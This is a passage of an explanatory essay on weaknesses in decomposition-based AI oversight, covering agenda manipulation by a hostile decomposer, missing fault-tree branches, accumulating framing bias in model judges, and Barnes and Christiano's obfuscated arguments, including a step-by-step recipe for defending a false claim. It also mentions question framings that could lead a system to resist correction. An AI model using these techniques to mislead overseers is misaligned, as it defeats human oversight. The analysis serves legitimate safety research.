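| Pharmacist | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Engineer | Yes | No | No |
| Nurse | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the decomposer asks the three judges about the two parts separately, each part passes by two votes to one, and the aggregation rule turns the two passes into "safe". If it asks them whether the pump is safe, two of the three say no. Both are normal ways to run a review, so a decomposer that can predict the judges' views can pick the one that gives the answer it wants.

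This is the *discursive dilemma*, which legal scholars first noticed in courts with several judges. List and Pettit (2002) showed in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* that it can arise in any group that has to reach verdicts on connected questions. In one of their examples, three employees must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. Each will agree only if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee doubts a different point, so every point passes two to one, although all three oppose the purchase.

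With more parts, even large majorities can be misleading. If ten people judge ten parts of the pump and each finds a different part faulty, every part passes by nine votes to one, even though all ten people would reject the pump.

Each way of asking is better in some cases. Suppose each of the three judges is right about each part 80% of the time, independently. A sound pump then passes about 80% of the time if the judges are asked about the parts, and about 70% of the time if they are asked directly. But a pump with a broken alarm also passes about 9% of the time if they are asked about the parts, compared with 7% if they are asked directly. An honest decomposer could reasonably prefer either form, so the choice alone is not evidence of manipulation.

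In an oversight tree, one panel might answer the question about dosing and another the question about the alarm. Nobody would then have a view on both parts or be in a position to object to the result.

Using copies of one judge would reduce the disagreement, but a similar problem can arise with a single judge who has to answer yes or no. Suppose a judge is 90% sure that each of ten independent parts works. The judge says yes ten times, so the tree's final answer is that the pump is safe. Asked directly, the same judge would put the chance that all ten parts work at about 35% (0.9¹⁰) and say no. Passing the percentages up the tree and multiplying them would avoid this, but only if the parts were known to be independent.

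### Why changing the voting rule does not solve the problem

List and Pettit asked whether some rule other than majority voting would avoid the dilemma. They considered rules that meet three conditions:

- The rule works for every combination of views, as long as each person's own views are complete and consistent.
- It gives every person equal weight.
- It treats every statement in the same way, so two statements with the same supporters receive the same verdict.

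They proved that no such rule can guarantee a complete and consistent set of verdicts that includes everything that follows from them.

The pump example shows why this is true for three judges. Under the last two conditions, only the number of supporters matters. Three statements have two supporters each: "the pump doses accurately", "the alarm works" and "at least one of these is false". If two supporters are enough, the group accepts all three statements and contradicts itself. If two are not enough, the group rejects all three, but rejecting the third means accepting the first two, so the group contradicts itself again.

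A group can avoid the problem by giving up one of the conditions. It could let one person decide everything, which would remove the protection of having several judges. It could also vote on only some of the questions and work out the rest by logic, as in a tree where judges answer only the subquestions.

The difficulty with voting on only some questions is that someone has to choose them. List and Pettit pointed out that nothing marks certain statements as the natural starting points, and that one person's premise may be another's conclusion. In the pump example, a majority accepts the dosing, accepts the alarm and rejects the pump. Any two of these verdicts determine the third:

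| Questions the tree puts to a vote | What it then has to conclude |
|---|---|
| Dosing and alarm | The pump is safe |
| Dosing and overall safety | The alarm is faulty |
| Alarm and overall safety | The dosing is inaccurate |

The decomposer can therefore choose whether the hospital approves the pump and, if it doesn't, which part gets the blame. In each case, a majority of the judges disagrees with the conclusion.

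The order of the subquestions can also decide the answer. List and Pettit described a political party that promises lower taxes in January and more defence spending in June, each time by majority vote. When it has to decide in September whether to cut other spending, its earlier promises may require the cuts even if most members oppose them. In a decomposition tree, earlier answers that are treated as settled could force a later answer in the same way.

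Another way to avoid contradiction is to require more than a simple majority. A group voting on k statements can't contradict itself if it accepts only those supported by more than (k − 1)/k of its members. The ten-part pump review involves 11 statements, ten about the parts and one about the whole, so each would need more than 10/11 of the votes, or about 91%. The nine-to-one votes would fall just short. But the group would often reach no verdict, and List and Pettit expected that most groups that required near-unanimity on everything would get nothing done.

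The dilemma also disappears if the judges can stand in a line so that, on every question, all the yeses are on one side and all the noes on the other, as List (2002) proved in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*. The line might run from the most trusting judge to the most sceptical. If the number of judges is odd, majority voting then gives the same answers as the middle judge, whose views are consistent. The three pump judges can't line up like this, because each is alone against the other two on one of the three questions and so would have to stand at one of the line's two ends.

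### Choosing the agenda on purpose

In *Judgment aggregation and agenda manipulation*, Dietrich (2016) studied how someone could influence a group's conclusions by choosing the questions it considers. For example, the chair of a central bank's board might want the board to conclude that prices will rise, but know that most members disagree. The chair could then replace that question with two others: "Will the economy grow?" and "If it grows, will prices rise?"

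Suppose a three-member group votes on two statements, that there will be growth and that growth would raise prices. One member says yes to both. Another expects no growth but agrees that growth would raise prices. The third expects growth without higher prices. Both statements pass by two votes to one, and together they imply that prices will rise, although two of the three members believe they will not.

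Dietrich defined three kinds of protection against this and worked out what each requires. With *basic* protection, changing the agenda can't reverse the group's verdict on any question it votes on under both agendas. With *full* protection, changing the agenda also can't reverse anything that follows from the verdicts. *Focal* protection covers only conclusions that every member accepts, whether or not those conclusions are on the agenda.

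Basic protection requires the group to decide each question using only the members' answers to that question. The rules for different agendas must also fit together, so that adding questions does not force the group to contradict its earlier verdicts. Full protection extends both requirements to everything that the answers settle. Focal protection requires the group to adopt the complete set of answers of one of its members, although it may choose a different member each time. (This last result assumes that a group whose members agree on everything adopts their shared view.)

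These requirements turn out to be very hard to meet:

- Full protection is possible on an agenda with more than one issue only if the group always follows the same member or always gives the same answers regardless of what its members think.
- Basic and focal protection together require the group to follow one member on almost every agenda. The exceptions are agendas with at most two issues and *nested* agendas, in which the statements form a chain and each implies the next.
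- Basic protection alone forces the group to follow one member only when the questions are closely connected, as they are when it ranks three or more options. This result and the previous one also assume that the group adopts a view on which all members fully agree.

A nested version of the pump review would ask whether the dosing error is at most 1%, at most 2% and at most 5%. Anyone who accepts the first statement must accept the others. Majority voting works well here, and adding or removing a threshold doesn't change the verdicts on the rest. But a review of a pump has to cover dosing, alarms and batteries, and statements about these aren't nested.

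The hospital can get basic protection for the questions about dosing, the alarm and the pump as a whole without giving one judge all the power. It could let any judge veto any part. The nurse would veto the dosing and the engineer would veto the alarm, so the pump would fail whether the decomposer asked about the parts or the whole.

However, the tree's answer would then be that neither part works, although all three judges believe that at least one does. The rule would also reject most good pumps. If judges are right about each part 80% of the time, as before, a good pump would pass only when all six answers were correct, which happens about 26% of the time.

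Dietrich's results show when an agenda setter can manipulate the outcome, but not how often such opportunities arise. If the judges agree on everything, there are no conflicting majorities to exploit. The results assume that each judge's views don't depend on what else is on the agenda. Dietrich noted that if they did, a manipulator would have further opportunities.

### Agendas in real committees

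When a group compares options two at a time, the order of the votes alone can decide the winner. Suppose the hospital is choosing between pumps A, B and C. The pharmacist prefers them in the order A, B, C, the engineer in the order B, C, A, and the nurse in the order C, A, B. If the first vote is between A and B, A wins, and C then beats A. If the first vote is between B and C, B wins, and A then beats B. The decomposer can make any of the three pumps win by leaving it out of the first vote.

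Plott and Levine first used this kind of influence in a large flying club they both belonged to, as they describe in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978). The club had to choose its fleet of aircraft by majority vote at a single meeting. Earlier discussions had reduced hundreds of thousands of possible fleets to a few hundred, but members still disagreed strongly. Plott and Levine had their own preferences and a chance to shape the agenda. They split the decision into a series of votes that each narrowed the options, and the club chose the fleet they had planned for.

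One success could have been luck, so they also ran laboratory experiments. Committees of volunteers voted by majority on a fixed set of options. Each member's pay depended on which option won, so the experimenters could keep preferences the same while changing the agenda. Committees with the same preferences chose different options under different agendas.

The agenda's influence depended on how people vote when each choice is between two groups of options. In Plott and Levine's model, some people vote for the group that contains their favourite, others avoid the group that contains the option they like least, and others choose the group whose options they like more on average. An agenda setter who knows roughly how members vote can divide the options to favour a particular outcome. In an earlier working paper on the project, *On Using the Agenda to Influence Group Decisions*, Levine and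 Plott (1975) concluded that the influence was systematic enough to model mathematically.

Plott and Levine claimed only that controlling the agenda is enough "within a range of circumstances", and did not know where that range ended. Casella (2008), in *Storable Votes and Agenda Order Control*, later found a case outside it in an experiment with committees that voted on a known series of proposals. Each member had one bonus vote to use on any proposal, and the chair chose the order. The participants had trouble identifying the strategies that would have made the order informative, and tended to use the bonus vote on the proposal they cared about most. Their payoffs were effectively the same as if nobody had controlled the order.

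A decomposer chooses which subquestions go on the list as well as their order, whereas Casella's chair could only rearrange a list that everyone already knew. The judges may never find out which subquestions the decomposer left out.

### What people miss when a branch is missing

A decomposer can leave out a question even when the judges all agree. In the misleading pump review, the decomposer never asked what happens to the dose as the battery drains. Experiments with *fault trees*, diagrams that sort the possible causes of a failure into branches, suggest that people reading a finished tree often don't notice such gaps.

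*Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978; reprinted 2012) reports an experiment that used a tree of reasons why a car might not start. The tree had branches for the battery, the starting system, the ignition, the fuel system, other engine problems, vandalism and "all other problems". Some college students saw the full tree, and others saw a version with three branches removed. Both groups estimated what share of failures belonged to each branch they saw.

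The students who saw the full tree attributed a total of 39% of failures to the starting system, the ignition and vandalism, and another 7.8% to "all other problems". If those who saw the tree without these three branches had noticed the missing causes, they should have attributed about 46.8% of failures to "all other problems", but they attributed 14%.

| Branches missing | Expected share for "all other problems" | Actual share |
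|---|---|---|
| None | – | 7.8% |
| Starting system, ignition, vandalism | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| Battery, fuel system, other engine problems | 61.1% | 22.7% |

Students thus moved only about 16% of the missing share into "all other problems" in one case and 28% in the other. They moved most of it to the branches they could still see. When the tree did not mention a dead battery, they largely left it out of their estimates, even though it is one of the most familiar reasons a car won't start.

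Fischhoff and colleagues repeated the experiment with experienced mechanics. The mechanics did better, but their estimate for "all other problems" still rose only about half as much as it should have.

People also considered a branch more important when the researchers split it into two, although adding detail within branches had only small effects. In the pump review, a decomposer could therefore make handling errors seem more important by giving staff training and supervision separate branches.

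Later studies looked at why people adjust so little. People may trust whoever drew the tree and assume that anything missing is unimportant, they may be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or they may find it harder to think of causes the tree doesn't mention. Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested all three explanations in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* and concluded that difficulty thinking of missing causes was a broad threat to such estimates. Uncertainty about branches sometimes made the problem worse.

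Warning judges that the decomposer might be hostile could be enough to defend a tree if misplaced trust were the whole explanation. But if judges can't think of the missing cause, a warning may make them more cautious without helping them find it.

Expertise only partly helps with this. In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased, but they too failed to adjust fully for the missing branches.

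A designer might add a branch to the pump tree for the probability that something else is wrong. Suppose the hidden battery fault causes 40% of the incidents. If the judge adjusted as little as the students did, the estimate for "something else" would rise by only about 6 to 11 percentage points. The experiments tested people, and a language model might do better. But those people saw the whole diagram, and a node given only a few words of the tree would have even less chance of noticing what is missing.

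### Two reasonable questions that combine badly

A decomposer can also produce a bad result when the judges answer every question correctly and the questions leave out nothing obvious. Christiano's example was the pair "What does the user want?" and "What behavior is best according to those values?", which together could lead a system to resist correction.

The hospital could run into the same problem on a smaller scale. The decomposer asks what the hospital wants from its pumps, and a node reasonably answers that it wants few incident reports. The decomposer then asks which pump would lead to the fewest reports. Nurses usually file a report after an alarm, so another node picks the pump whose alarm rarely sounds. Both nodes answer honestly, but the system ends up recommending a dangerous pump.

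Christiano's rewording presents the first answer as a best guess and then asks what the system should do. To see why this matters, suppose the system's best guess is that the hospital mainly wants low running costs, and this guess has a 70% chance of being right. Buying the cheapest pump is worth 100 points if the guess is right and nothing if it is wrong. Checking with the hospital first ensures the right choice but loses 5 points.

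A node that treats the guess as fact scores buying now at 100 points and checking first at 95, so it buys. If it instead accounts for the chance that the guess is wrong, the expected score for buying now falls to 70 while checking first stays at 95, so it checks.

Dai had misread Christiano's original example. He assumed that the description of the user's values would already include the uncertainty, and that the node would take it into account. Christiano replied that including the uncertainty would not be enough. The node must also understand that the description is meant to capture what this particular user wants, because only then will it recognise a correction from the user as useful information. It should also notice when a plan depends on preventing the user from stopping it, and treat that as a reason to reject the plan.

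Another reader suggested that the original question might be safe if the node had a good enough model of the user and didn't pursue the best score too aggressively. Christiano thought the question could never be reliably safe and was a bad one to ask.

The purpose of the question also matters. Christiano considered it fine to work out what best fits someone's values to predict which action that person would judge best. The danger comes from using the same reasoning to decide what to do. An inspector who saw only the wording of the question could not tell which purpose the tree served.

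Dai guessed that more than 80% of readers had probably been confused by the example too, even though they read the two short questions side by side in an article about how such questions can go wrong. Someone who checked the questions one at a time would be much less likely to spot the problem.

### What a trusted decomposer would have to know

A per-node input limit does not prevent any of this. "Does the alarm work?" is only four words long, and the limit cannot apply to a question that nobody asks. The choice between asking about the pump's parts and asking about the whole pump is one bit of information, and that bit never appears in any node's input.

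The limit may even make the problem harder to notice, because Christiano's condition for splitting queries makes it hard to guess a subquestion's parent. A node asked about the alarm therefore can't tell what question the whole tree is meant to answer, let alone whether anyone has asked about the battery.

A hospital could instead rely on a decomposer it trusts, such as one of its own engineers. Good intentions would not be enough, since the mechanics in the fault-tree study overlooked things without having any reason to. The engineer would need to know how infusion pumps fail, including in ways the maker's file doesn't mention. Knowing whether the judges who doubt the pump all doubt the same part would help the engineer choose between asking about the parts and asking about the whole. The engineer would also need to know how the tree combines the answers and what the hospital will do with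 the result.

It may take little knowledge to divide a question plausibly, but making sure that the division doesn't mislead can take almost as much knowledge as answering the question. A hostile decomposer could exploit this difference in ways such as choosing a misleading division or splitting an easy problem into parts that nobody can solve.

The hospital could supply some of the missing knowledge with a standard list of tests for infusion pumps, written by people with no interest in the sale, which might include dosing on a low battery. It could also settle the questions before anyone knows the judges' views, because Dietrich's chair could choose the right agenda only by knowing how the members would vote. But settling the questions early would not add one that the decomposer had left out. Comparing several independent decompositions could reveal the omission if at least one of them included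 the low-battery test.

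## How small biases in wording add up

A decomposer that asks about everything that matters can still slant each question a little. Suppose an incident report describes a patient who received too little of a drug, and the evidence is evenly balanced between a mistake by the nurse and a fault in the pump. The review might go like this:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Could the nurse have missed a kink in the line? | Possibly |
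| Given a possible kink, how likely is a handling error? | Fairly likely |
| Given a likely handling error, does the report count against the pump? | Probably not |

Each answer is reasonable given its question, but the questions are all worded in a way that favours blaming the nurse, and the later ones take the previous answer as their premise. As a result, the report concludes that the pump was not at fault, when it should have left the matter open.

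The answering component can also add slant without stating anything false. *JANUS* (2026) measured how much language models slant true facts when they write towards a goal. On a scale from −1 to 1, the effect was about 0.2 for two small models when one judge model rated their sentences, and about 0.3 when another did.

### Adding up the shifts

Log-odds give a simple way to add such effects together. If a judge gives a claim probability p, the odds are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds:

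L = ln(p / (1 − p)).

A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 73% has log-odds of 1, and 27% has log-odds of −1. A new piece of independent evidence multiplies the odds by some factor, which adds a fixed amount to the log-odds. A simple model treats slanted wording the same way, as if it were a weak piece of evidence. If each slanted question adds 0.15, a judge who starts at 50% moves as follows:

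| Shifts in the same direction | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.15 | 54% |
| 5 | 0.75 | 68% |
| 10 | 1.5 | 82% |
| 20 | 3 | 95% |

An auditor is unlikely to notice if biased wording raises a judge's rate of "yes" answers from 50% to 54%. Even an auditor who knew that neutral wording led to "yes" exactly half the time would need about 1,400 answers to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level.

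If the shifts go up or down at random, most of them cancel. After twenty random shifts, the judge's estimate is between 34% and 66% about three times in four, and it reaches 95% only about once in a million. Careless wording therefore does little harm unless something pushes the shifts in the same direction.

Strong evidence also limits the damage, so this manipulation works best on questions where the evidence is closely balanced. Twenty shifts in the same direction raise a judge's probability from 10% to 69%, but from 1% to only 17%.

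### When the shifts add and when they don't

How much of the slant reaches the root answer depends on how the tree combines its answers. The next table assumes that neutral wording would give 50% and that every question has a slant of 0.15.

| How the tree uses the answers | Result |
|---|---|
| Each of 20 answers becomes the premise of the next question | 95% |
| A parent treats 20 answers as independent evidence and adds their log-odds | 95% |
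| A parent takes the majority of 21 yes-or-no answers | 64% |
| A parent averages 20 answers | 54% |

Averaging the answers doesn't remove a slant they all share, but it stops the slant from growing with the number of answers. Adding log-odds is the correct way to combine independent evidence, but a parent that adds the log-odds from twenty answers with the same slant counts that slant twenty times.

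Rounding an answer to yes or no can block a small shift. A node that is 90% sure the alarm works will still answer yes after a shift of 0.15 toward no, so the slight drop in confidence never reaches its parent. But near 50%, rounding can magnify a shift. A move from 49% to 53% turns a no into a yes, and the parent may then treat a nearly even question as settled.

Rules based on recorded numbers leave less room for interpretation, but wording can still bias a language model that applies them. *More or Less Wrong* (2025) found that wording can push models towards errors in one direction in simple number comparisons, where the right answer is "more", "less" or "equal". The test-records node in the pump review only compares delivered rates with set rates, yet a loaded adjective in its question could still affect the answer. An ordinary program could make the comparison without this risk.

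The accumulated slant also levels off if each node gives some weight to the original evidence. Suppose each node keeps 90% of the log-odds it receives, replaces the rest with its own neutral reading of the file, and then adds a slant of 0.15. The total slant approaches 0.15/(1 − 0.9) = 1.5, so the probability never passes 82%, however long the chain is. If each node keeps only half of what it receives, the limit is about 57%. A tight per-node input limit makes this correction harder, because a node that receives only a previous answer can't consult the file.

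### Unpacking a possibility into its parts

Psychologists have found ways to shift people's judgements without changing the facts. Tversky and Koehler proposed in *Support Theory* (1994) that people judge the probability of a description, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has some *support*, which is how strong the evidence for it seems to the person judging. The judged probability of a hypothesis H, as opposed to an alternative A, is

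P(H, A) = s(H) / (s(H) + s(A)),

where s is the support for each.

Listing the parts of a hypothesis, or *unpacking* it, tends to make people judge it more likely. For example, people give a higher probability to death from "heart disease, cancer, or other natural causes" than to death from "natural causes", although both phrases cover the same deaths. Unpacking the alternative lowers the probability people give to the original hypothesis.

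Tversky and Koehler tested whether people take the longer list as a hint from the experimenter. They asked people to take the last digit of their phone number and estimate what percentage of couples have that many children. A phone number contains no hint, but the estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%.

Under this theory, the odds of H against A are s(H)/s(A), so wording that raises the support for H by 16% adds 0.15 to the log-odds. In the pump review, the decomposer might get this effect by asking whether "a wrong setting, a kinked line or another handling error" caused the low dose, instead of whether "a handling error" did.

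The formula is approximate. It implies that a person's probabilities for a claim and its opposite add up to 100%, but Idson, Krantz and colleagues, in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, found totals above and below that.

Craig Fox and colleagues studied a related effect called *partition dependence*, in which the probabilities people give depend on how a question divides up the possibilities. People with little evidence tend to start by spreading probability evenly over the options they see. A judge who stopped there would give the pump a 50% chance of being at fault if the options were "the nurse" and "the pump", but 25% if they were "wrong setting", "kinked line", "missed alarm" and "the pump". The change in log-odds is 1.1, more than seven shifts of 0.15. A judge with good evidence should be affected much less.

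Researchers found a similar effect in the fault-tree experiments when they split one branch in two. An unpacked question is also hard to object to, because a more detailed list of causes usually looks more careful.

### How much wording moves a language model

Recent measurements suggest that a shift of 0.15 is modest for language models. In *FramingQA*, Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026) asked nine open models questions about law, medicine and finance, varying the wording but not the facts. On neutral multiple-choice questions, the models were right 55–62% of the time. When the question suggested the right answer, as in "Is the answer A?", accuracy rose to 70–90%, a shift of at least 0.3 in log-odds for every model. When the question suggested a wrong answer, accuracy was 48–62%, below the neutral score for all but two models.

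The same experiments suggest that the effects of different kinds of slant don't simply add up. With a neutral question and a premise that pointed to a wrong answer, Google's Gemma 3 27B was right 77.1% of the time. With a question that suggested the wrong answer, it was right 47.7% of the time. With both, it was right 51.9% of the time, so the slanted premise did no further harm once the question was slanted. If this holds in an oversight tree, restating each question neutrally could remove much of the slant, even when earlier answers are slanted.

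Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) found in *Framing the Narrative* that one-sided premises affected models' answers to political questions more than loaded terms did. They tested ten models on topics such as immigration and gun control. In some pairs of questions, only the loaded terms differed, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". In others, the question included a premise from one side, for example that immigration puts pressure on public services. On a five-point scale, answers to opposing versions differed by an average of 0.74 points for terms and 1.14 points for premises.

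Changing only the terms switched the side a model supported in 16.9% of pairs for the seven open-weight models and 4.2% for the three closed ones. The closed model GPT-6 Luna switched sides in 20.9% of multiple-choice pairs, while the other two closed models did so in at most 0.9%, so an overseer could gain a lot by choosing the judge carefully.

Political questions often have no agreed answer, and a loaded term can imply a real claim. This may explain why premises had more effect here than in *FramingQA*, where the facts settled the answer. Reviewers can check whether the pump delivered 98 millilitres, but many questions in a safety review, such as whether a fault is "minor", are partly matters of opinion.

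Asking a question repeatedly doesn't necessarily remove the bias introduced by its wording. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two instructions with the same meaning but different wording led to different majority verdicts on several of ten questions, even though each judge answered every question twenty times.

Question order also affects a judge that answers several questions in one session. Li and Ding (2026), in *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, had three models accept or reject the same 30 research proposals in 200 random orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 73.0% of the proposals that followed a rejection and 66.6% of those that followed an acceptance, a difference of about 0.3 in log-odds. The other two models showed the same tendency, and their decisions depended on up to three earlier decisions.

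Li and Ding modeled these effects as additions to the log-odds, as in the simple model above. When they tested their model on 100 new orderings, its 95% prediction ranges contained 34 of the 36 results they checked. But each acceptance made the next one less likely, so the effect worked against small biases adding up. An adversary would have to study a particular judge to know whether an earlier answer would make it more or less likely to accept the next one.

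### Persuasion in one mind and slant in the messages

Slant can build up in a single judge's memory or in the messages that judges pass to one another. Decomposition helps a great deal with the first problem. If every question goes to a fresh judge, no judge has a long conversation that gradually wears them down.

A long debate can change a model's stated views. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models for their views on moral and safety questions, had them debate another model for ten rounds, and then asked again. GPT-5 changed its stated view in 54.7% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4 in 24.9%. When the other model tried to persuade GPT-5 with facts and evidence, the figure rose to 72.7%.

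Geng and colleagues also varied the length of the conversation from two to ten rounds. Most of the change in stated views came early, while the models' choices of action kept shifting as the conversation went on. Reading a long text had less effect, changing between 6.7% and 27.2% of stated views on political questions, depending on the model. The change generally grew as the models read more of two conservative books, but usually came early with two progressive ones.

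An experiment seemed to show that people, too, are easier to mislead gradually. Gino and Bazerman (2009), in *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, showed 76 participants pictures of jars that each held about $10 in pennies. Participants approved or rejected estimates of the amount. They earned more for approving high estimates but risked a penalty if a spot check found an estimate too far off. For half the participants, the estimates rose by about 40 cents a round until they reached $14. For the others, the estimates stayed accurate for ten rounds and then jumped to $14. Over the last six rounds, when both groups saw the same inflated estimates, the first group approved 52% of them and the second group 24%.

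This result is now weak evidence. In 2025, Bazerman wrote on Many Co-Authors, a website where researchers report on the data behind their papers, that a direct replication had not confirmed the results, and he withdrew support for the paper's claims. Four experiments in *The Road to Bribery and Corruption* found the opposite pattern in people's own behaviour. Participants were more likely to commit a severely corrupt act when they could do so straight away than after first engaging in minor corruption.

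The log-odds argument doesn't depend on people having this weakness, because in a tree with a fresh judge at each node, no judge sees a series of small changes.

Even a score given without reasons can bias a fresh judge. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, had eight models score 20 texts from 0 to 5. In some runs, the prompt described the text as a revision and gave a score supposedly from an earlier judge, which the researchers had picked at random from below the pass mark of 4. Seven of the eight models gave lower scores on average in these runs. The largest drop was 0.71 points, for Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose pass rate fell by 22 percentage points.

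The effect also appeared in classification. On data from a company, a wrong label attributed to an earlier judge led a model to change about 10% of its correct answers to that label and prevented 48% of the corrections it would otherwise have made. A warning to disregard the earlier judgement improved accuracy on the company's data but did not reduce the effect on scores.

In closer tests of a few models, adding a low earlier score had a large effect, but changing its exact value made little difference. This is another sign that small influences may not add up indefinitely, but it also means that one slanted answer may be enough to sway the next judge.

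*Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation* (2026) found that feedback from readers and earlier judges raised scores in every setting it tested. Changing the texts' labels or stated authorship moved scores by at most 1.57 percentage points. A designer who shuffles labels but still shows judges earlier verdicts may therefore be correcting the smaller bias.

Messages can also change over many steps when nobody is trying to slant them. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) had models repeatedly translate documents out of English and back. Small changes in phrasing and fact accumulated as the chains grew longer. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) passed texts through 100 rounds of AI-to-AI communication. The changes built up in the text itself and did not depend on any model's memory. Human readers could miss these changes, or even prefer the altered text.

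An oversight tree differs somewhat from these chains because a parent usually receives answers from several children and can detect disagreements between them. This protection is weaker when all the children have the same tendencies.

### Drift without an adversary

Even without an adversary, the judges' expectations can push the shifts in the same direction. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) summarises models of learning in which each person sees only what the previous person produced. In these models, the chain drifts away from the evidence and towards what the learners already expected.

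Experiments with people show something similar. Dallimore et al., in *Many mickles make a muckle*, passed descriptions of women's and men's personalities along a chain of participants, each of whom reproduced them from memory. Gender stereotypes re-emerged after only four steps.

The participant who told Udell to worry more about self-sustaining patterns than about adversaries had explored the idea in an earlier post on HCH. In that post, an *attractor* is a small set of messages where a person who receives one will respond with another from the set. For instance, very sad text might lead a person to write more very sad text. Strong attractors pull people back after small departures. The participant therefore thought that a precisely designed image that brainwashed people into passing it on would be a poor attractor, because it could not recover from small changes.

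Questions going down the tree can easily settle into a pattern, because the first question each person asks depends only on the question they received. Answers going up also depend on the original question and on the other answers, so a pattern there can persist only with some probability. The author thought the importance of these patterns, called attractors, would depend on how deep the tree is compared with how quickly they appear.

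A made-up example shows why depth matters. Suppose that at each level, an answer outside a bad pattern has a 5% chance of falling into it, and an answer already inside has a 1% chance of escaping. After 4 levels, 18% of answers are in the pattern. After 20 levels, 59% are, and with more levels the share approaches 83%.

Two features of HCH might make its attractors stronger than those in a person's ordinary thinking. Every node is a copy of the same person, so nobody brings a different outlook, and the nodes communicate through short messages that lose most of the context. The author expected copying to make attractors longer-lived, stranger and easier to fall into. A person in the tree might try to escape an attractor by asking copies for the arguments that would change their mind the most, but the author feared this search would mostly turn up attractors.

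A critic replied that human researchers face the same danger, because if a good enough imitation of them would end up in a strange pattern, their own research is probably doomed too. The critic also suggested using a group of different people and giving them more time at each step. The author agreed that people also drift over a lifetime, but thought the short messages and identical copies made the drift worse in HCH. Another commenter was more worried that HCH would be a giant bureaucracy with the usual failings.

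The disagreement is partly about how strongly the shifts favor one direction, but in a long chain even a weak tendency can produce a large total shift. Suppose each step shifts the log-odds by 0.15, with a 60% chance of going one way and a 40% chance of going the other. After 20 steps the expected total is 0.6, which would move a probability of 50% to about 65% and is hard to tell apart from chance. After 100 steps it is 3, which would move 50% to about 95%. Random variation grows too, but only with the square root of the number of steps.

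A tight per-node input limit makes a tree deeper. If a parent can read only two short answers, the tree needs 18 levels to combine the pump file's 150,000 ten-word pieces. If it can read 20, four levels are enough. Suppose the parents average their children's answers and each level adds a slant of 0.15. A balanced question then ends at about 94% in the deep tree and 65% in the shallow one. However, the shallow tree's looser limit leaves more room for single-node attacks.

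## Arguments in which no single step looks wrong

Slanted wording leaves a small trace in every question where it appears, but a dishonest argument can confine its error to one false step among true ones. Such an argument is hardest to refute when no one, including the model that wrote it, can identify the false step.

Suppose the hospital's records show that patients on the new pump often receive too little of their drugs. The pump must dose badly under some conditions, but nobody has worked out which. A model arguing that the pump is safe lists 100 combinations of flow rate, battery charge and drug, and claims that the pump doses accurately under each one. Ninety-nine of these claims are true. An engineer who tests one combination at random has a 1% chance of finding the false claim, and testing 50 raises that chance only to 50%.

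### A flaw that neither side can find

Barnes and Christiano called this the *obfuscated arguments* problem in *Debate update* (2020). They had been testing *debate*, a method related to the oversight tree. In debate, two AI systems defend opposing answers and a judge picks the winner. In the tests, people played all the parts and argued about physics problems.

One debater splits an argument into subclaims, then the debaters pick one to dispute and split it again, until they reach a claim simple enough to judge. The judge therefore follows a single path through a tree of claims that may be far too large to read. This works if the honest debater knows which branch contains the error. In an obfuscated argument, both debaters know the conclusion is false, but only a few of the many steps are wrong and neither debater knows which.

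Checking steps one at a time can fail to show that an argument is probably flawed. If an argument has 100 independent steps, each 99% likely to be true, the probability that all of them are true is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Someone who believes each step should therefore still think the conclusion is probably unproven. But if 100 judges each see one step, each judge sees a claim that is 99% likely to be true and accepts it. If exactly one step is false, a reviewer must check 95 steps to have a 95% chance of finding it.

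Splitting the argument into finer steps makes this worse. With 1,000 steps that are each 99.9% likely to be true, the chance that all are true is still about 37%, but each step looks ten times safer. If only one step is flawed, checking a step at random finds it only 0.1% of the time. A tight limit on each node's input pushes a tree towards this kind of splitting.

Barnes and Christiano illustrated the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number used as a challenge in cryptography. A quick test proves that the number is not prime without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater can argue that there are no factors below some value X and none above it, then split each range again. The honest debater knows that one of the two claims is false, but would have to factor the number to say which.

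They did not expect this example to defeat a real debate, because the honest debater could explain to the judge that factoring is unusually hard. Their physics examples worried them more, because they could build obfuscated arguments for every physics question they were studying and saw no easy way to find the flaws without reading every step.

### How to build one

The method needs no special knowledge of where the error lies:

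1. Start with the answer to defend, whether or not it is true.
2. Pick a related subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong.
3. Argue that the subclaim is true and that it supports the answer.
4. Do the same for each of these two new claims, and keep going.

A version in formal logic shows why this works. To defend a false claim F, the debater picks a statement A that has a 50% chance of being true, and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". The first assertion is false if A is false, and the second is false if A is true, so exactly one is false, and finding out which requires determining whether A is true. Splitting each assertion again gives four, each with a 25% chance of being the false one. After ten rounds, only one of 1,024 assertions is false.

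In a comment on the post, Barnes described the equivalent for iterated amplification as a decomposition that includes questions the model can't answer. The resulting tree of questions can return a wrong answer and look just like a good tree that returns a right one, unless someone expands all of it. A hostile decomposer can produce such a tree by breaking an easy question into subquestions that are too hard for the model answering them.

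### Why honest arguments look the same

Honest arguments are often long and depend on every step, so a judge who distrusts all arguments of this form would distrust honest ones too. An expert may know an answer from experience, but an argument that a layperson can follow has to spell out everything the expert takes for granted. Barnes and Christiano drew up two partial honest arguments for comparison. They filled in less than half of each argument tree, and one already had about 30 steps. The two sides' probabilities for a final claim were never further apart than about 100% and 96%, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side.

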